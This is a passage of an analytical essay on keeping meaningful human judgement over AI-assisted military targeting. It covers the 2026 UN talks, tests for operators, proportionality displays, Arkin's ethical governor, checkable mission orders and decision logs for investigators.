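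American and Russian diplomats rewrote the text in the final 15 hours of talks in September and removed the requirement that systems be "predictable and reliable", according to *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards' from UN* (Yu, 2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation. Citing the same investigation, 谭 lists two more deletions: taking ethical considerations into account, and human review, before a strike, of targets identified by AI. Neither account mentions the interface clause.

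The group adopted the report on 4 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, records that the group's chair called the result "monumental" and that Austria's delegate complained that important paragraphs had been deleted at the last minute. The adopted elements include a requirement for "control and human judgment", but Russia insisted that states should decide for themselves what form control takes. Turkey had already said, in another United Nations transcript, that these words set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

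The chair also recorded an understanding that the text covers weapons that choose their own targets within a category, such as any truck in an area, but not weapons used against a particular formation that the attackers have picked out themselves. On that reading, the Ukrainian drones that fly the last stretch to a truck the pilot has marked would probably fall outside the text, and so would software that only recommends targets to people.

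In November the treaty's members had to decide what to do with the report. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) recounts that a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that this leaves open whether any future measures will be binding. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had considered the September text a sufficient basis for a treaty, despite the cuts. Even a treaty based on that text would have settled little for interface designers.

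### "Appropriate" without a test

The American government told the UN group in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no single level of human judgement suits every situation. That is reasonable, because a ship's gun has to shoot down incoming missiles too quickly to allow the deliberation that a planned strike on a house requires.

Suppose a designer is choosing between two screens. One shows the label "armed" and an approve button for ten seconds. The other shows the sources, their ages and a button for requesting another look, and allows a minute. The maker of either could claim that the operator exercises appropriate judgement, and the phrase is too vague to prove the claim wrong. The directive requires realistic testing of the weapon but sets no pass mark for the operator's decisions.

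A buyer could, for example, require operators to reject at least 90 percent of wrong labels within the time a mission allows. If they rejected all 29 wrong labels in a trial, the buyer could be 95 percent confident that they met the standard, because operators who catch exactly 90 percent would reject all 29 less than 5 percent of the time. The buyer would also need to limit how many correct labels operators may reject, because otherwise operators who rejected every label would pass.

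If the software gets one label in twenty wrong, the trial would need about 580 labels to produce 29 errors, so testers would have to plant some. Operators become more suspicious when they see errors more often than usual, so planted errors could make an interface look safer than it is.

### What a commander needs to judge proportionality

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, legal scholar Jessica Dorsey (2025) examines the hardest of these judgements, proportionality, which weighs civilian harm against military advantage. The law compares a commander's decision with what a reasonable commander would have done. In the 2003 *Galić* case, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person, "making reasonable use of the information available", would have expected. Dorsey argues that proportionality is a qualitative judgement that depends on context, and that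 fast decision support can weaken it by narrowing what commanders consider and shortening the time they spend considering it.

If she is right, a screen for approving strikes needs to show at least:

- **The advantage:** what this attack would achieve today, in words. A target's place in a ranking doesn't explain that.
- **The people nearby:** how many civilians may be there, how anyone knows, and when someone last looked.
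- **The blind spots:** rooms, streets and times of day that no sensor has covered.
- **The alternatives:** a smaller weapon, a later hour or no attack, with the likely cost of each.
- **The deadline:** how long the commander can wait, and what would be lost by waiting.

The form of the estimate also matters. "Expected civilian deaths: 2" could mean that two people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 90 percent chance nobody dies and a 10 percent chance the missile kills twenty. The average is the same in both cases, but a commander might accept one and refuse the other.

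Some designers might go further and display a proportionality score. Ralston's argument for writing down the value of a life partly supports this, because people can challenge an explicit number. But a score has to put military advantage and deaths on one scale, and deciding how they compare is the commander's job. A green "proportionate" label would present someone else's judgement as a fact about the target. If a military does use such a score, the commander should at least see the military advantage and deaths used to calculate it, and who decided their relative weight.

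### UNIDIR's advice on interfaces

Puscas's 2022 report for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, tried to make the debate about human control more practical. She describes three ways of keeping control of an autonomous weapon: limiting the weapon, for instance to certain types of target; limiting where it operates; and letting people supervise it during use. The interface matters most for supervision, which is the fallback when the limits fail or the situation has changed since the planning.

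Puscas, who interviewed eight experts (including Endsley) and drew many lessons from cars, makes four main points. An interface has to help trained users achieve their goals. Its designers should plan how the person and the AI will work together, because the screen is only part of that. Operators of systems that keep learning need new kinds of training, since the system's behaviour may change after they train on it. Explanations of the AI's reasoning can help, but they also add complexity.

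Her first point is incomplete, because the usual definition of usability takes the user's goals as given. If a unit's goal is to approve fifty targets a day, an interface that makes approval quick counts as highly usable.

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS has since recommended that a weapon should not significantly change its own mission parameters, including through real-time learning, without human intervention. This would ease the training problem by limiting the changes that cause it. The pooled Australian experiments on transparency displays further support Puscas's caution about explanations.

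### The Australian method and seventeen vehicles

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which Australia's defence department released in 2021, is a set of questions for project managers. It came out of a workshop and does not represent government policy. The questions fall under five "facets": who is responsible for the AI, how people control it, how far they can trust it, how they can use it lawfully, and how the system records its actions. The facets cover twenty topics, including education and surrender.

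Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022), in *Case Study*, were the first to apply the method formally. They applied it to an imagined system that lets one operator command many uncrewed vehicles, based largely on a real prototype called Allied IMPACT. The operator calls a "play", such as "search an area", as a coach does in American football, and the software proposes a vehicle and a plan. In a 2018 exercise, one person managed 17 vehicles this way. Since a single vehicle usually needs about four people, Gaetjens and colleagues note that one operator could replace 68.

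That is a heavy workload, even with good software. If the operator spends 15 seconds on each of the 17 vehicles in turn, each one goes unattended for four minutes at a time.

The method includes a six-step checklist:

1. Describe the military setting.
2. Explain which decisions the AI supports.
3. Explain how it works with its operators to ensure effective and ethical decisions, and what guards against misuse.
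4. Explain the frameworks that will apply.
5. Bring in subject experts.
6. Verify and validate the system.

For the prototype, the third step leads to two safeguards. One is a program that checks proposed plans against policy, but in the exercise its policies covered only airspace and conflicting routes, so it wasn't set up to check for a crowd beneath the drones. The other is a weapons board, based on the laws of war, that takes the operator through nine required steps before release. If those steps take two minutes, the 16 other vehicles go without attention for that time, which gives the operator a reason to hurry.

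When Gaetjens and colleagues adapted the checklist, they went through all twenty topics and wrote seven hypothetical scenarios where they saw serious risk. The scenarios cover subjects such as conflicting information, the transfer of tactical control, overriding the system, flawed data sets and an attack. The researchers advise developers that the fastest or most accurate algorithm may not be the best one for the person who has to decide. A slower program that reasons more the way people are supposed to may serve a commander better, because the commander can follow its reasoning. They also call for research on what information good judgement needs and how to convey it quickly.

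Australia's defence department lacked an adequate accountability framework for decisions made by and with AI. It also needed to work on educating operators, commanders and developers, and on managing the data behind the systems. These policy gaps lay outside the software, and a designer can't close the accountability gap with a better interface. If nobody has settled whether the operator or the commander answers for a plan that software proposed, the log will record who approved the plan, but responsibility for it will still be open to dispute.

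The study was small, with one full-time post for three months, a demonstration, documents, and interviews with six experts, two of whom were also its authors. It shows that the method can identify questions worth asking, but it did not test whether operators make better decisions with a system built using the method.

### Arkin's ethical governor

A more ambitious idea is to build the limits into the weapon. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan described a program that sits between a robot's decision to fire and its weapon. The name comes from the governor that keeps a steam engine from running too fast.

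The program holds two lists, one of prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and one of obligations drawn from the mission's orders. It permits a shot only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. It then looks for a combination of available weapon and firing position whose estimated civilian harm stays within a limit people have set according to military necessity, and blocks the shot if there is none. In a simulation, the program stopped a drone from attacking fighters who had gathered in a cemetery.

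Arkin added a responsibility adviser for the people in charge. Before a mission, it shows them what they are authorising and requires them to accept responsibility explicitly. During the mission, an operator can always stop an attack. Overriding the system's refusal to fire is meant to be harder. The system shows which prohibitions the shot would break, and a second person has to agree. Making it harder to override a refusal than to stop an attack is a good design choice, since a mistaken refusal can usually be corrected, unlike a mistaken killing. Requiring people to accept responsibility is more doubtful, because acceptance does not by itself give operators any new information or options.

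The simulation showed that the logic works when the program has correct information, in this case that the place was a cemetery and the people were fighters. The main objection, which the roboticist Noel Sharkey pressed early on, is that machines can't reliably tell fighters from civilians, so the governor will apply sound rules to wrong descriptions. For example, the governor might forbid attacks on anyone whose probability of being armed is below 75 percent. If the fusion software counts one camera twice and reports 81 percent when the correct figure is 32, the governor will allow the attack. In such cases, about two thirds of the people it cleared for attack would be unarmed.

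Arkin argued that machines need only behave better than soldiers, who get frightened and angry. That is a fair standard, but a simulation with perfect knowledge can't show that a machine meets it. The governor makes more sense as an extra check on human decisions than as a reason to let machines attack on their own. If it can only veto attacks that people have already approved, its errors can cause missed targets but can't start an attack that nobody approved. Even then, operators might check less carefully because they expect the governor to catch their mistakes.

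### Mission orders that software can check

In *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* (2018), Don Brutzman, Curtis Blais and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School proposed writing a robot's mission, including its ethical limits, in a structured language that both officers and software can read. Their starting point is that military units already handle moral problems by giving qualified people lawful orders. On this view, a robot doesn't need a moral philosophy if its orders contain the right limits and a person remains responsible for them.

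Each mission consists of goals, and each goal can end in success, failure or an exception such as a breach of a limit. The mission order states what happens next in each case. In a search for a sailor overboard, an uncrewed vehicle might stay beside the sailor and signal if it succeeds, report the area already searched if it fails, and ask a person for instructions if an exception occurs. Designers can attach ethical constraints to goals, such as requiring human approval before any use of force.

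The advantage is that software can check the whole order before launch. Five goals in sequence, each with three possible endings, give at most 243 routes through the mission. A program can go through them all and flag any that leads to weapon use without human approval. Officers would struggle to do that by reading the order, and nobody can do it for a neural network that maps images to actions. The school's group demonstrated the approach mostly in simulation, with scenarios that included a lifeboat and pirates seizing a merchant ship.

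The check covers only the order, so a mission can pass on all 243 routes and still go wrong because the camera mistook a fishing boat for a pirate skiff. The order guarantees that a person is asked for approval, but not that the person knows enough to answer. Somebody also has to foresee the exceptions. A robot that finds two sailors when its orders mention one needs either a general rule or a supervisor who is paying attention.

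### A record of the decision

Even with these methods, investigators need to find out afterwards what happened. The best legal model for a record is a civilian one, the EU's AI Act, which requires remote biometric identification systems to log when they were in use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A record of a strike decision needs more, because investigators have to reconstruct a judgement and not just a match. The example below uses the armed man in the village again.

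| Entry | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| What the screen displayed | Replay of the screen, including zoom level and closed windows | Was the child in view? |
| Sources and their ages | Two flags, both from one camera, the older taken nine minutes ago | Did the software count one source twice? |
| Confidence and settings | "81%", assuming 1 in 20 armed, with a threshold of 50% | Who chose these numbers, and did they still fit? |
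| Time available | Alert at 14:02:00, deadline at 14:02:40, decision at 14:02:31 | Could anyone have checked the evidence? |
| Options | Approve or reject; "look again" greyed out because no drone was free | Did the operator have a real alternative? |
| Reason given | "Rifle visible on video at 14:01:50" | Does the video support it? |
| What followed | Passed to the commander as "confirmed armed" | Did doubt disappear on the way? |

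For the strike in Minab, such a record would show whether planners could see how old the school's entry was. It also suits the legal test of the reasonable commander, which depends only on the information available at the time.

Software can capture everything in the table except the reason. The US Army's target would leave a 20-person cell 72 seconds per decision, and typing a reason for 20 seconds would take more than a quarter of that. Speaking the reason or marking the part of the image that settled the matter would be quicker. Marking would also help operators notice, before they approve, when they can't point to anything in the image that supports the decision.

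### When the record proves only that someone pressed a button

A detailed record can still contain little useful information about an operator's judgement. The replay shows what was on the screen, but not what the operator looked at. Eye tracking could help, but it would involve the surveillance that Longo warns about, and people can look at a figure without taking it in. The reasons operators record can also become less informative over time. If a menu lists "visual confirmation" first, tired operators will pick it, and after a month the log will contain thousands of identical explanations.

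It is therefore easier to disprove careful review from the record than to prove it. If the evidence takes a minute to open and read, and the operator approved after 20 seconds without opening it, the operator did not check it, whatever reasons they stated. If the operator kept the window open for two minutes, they may have reviewed the evidence carefully or been answering a radio call.

Reviewers can learn more from many records than from one. They can compare the recorded reasons with the video in a random sample that includes rejections and alerts that expired unanswered, and check whether approvals get faster towards the end of a shift. They can also plant a few wrong labels during operator training and see whether the operators whose logs look thorough are the ones who catch them.

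Whether operators write honestly depends on how their records are used. International rules for investigating air accidents make prevention the sole purpose of an inquiry and restrict the use of cockpit recordings for other purposes. A military could similarly keep records of ordinary mistakes out of disciplinary proceedings, while allowing disciplinary access when a crime is suspected. Otherwise, records meant to show how the interface failed will become evidence against operators, who will learn to write whatever protects them.

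The record should also name the people who chose the settings. If it lists the operator but not the officer who earlier lowered the threshold, or the contractor who left the base rate at 1 in 20, the blame will always fall on the operator, as the person closest to the event. Someone outside the unit should also hold a copy of the log, because a unit with the only copy could lose or classify it.
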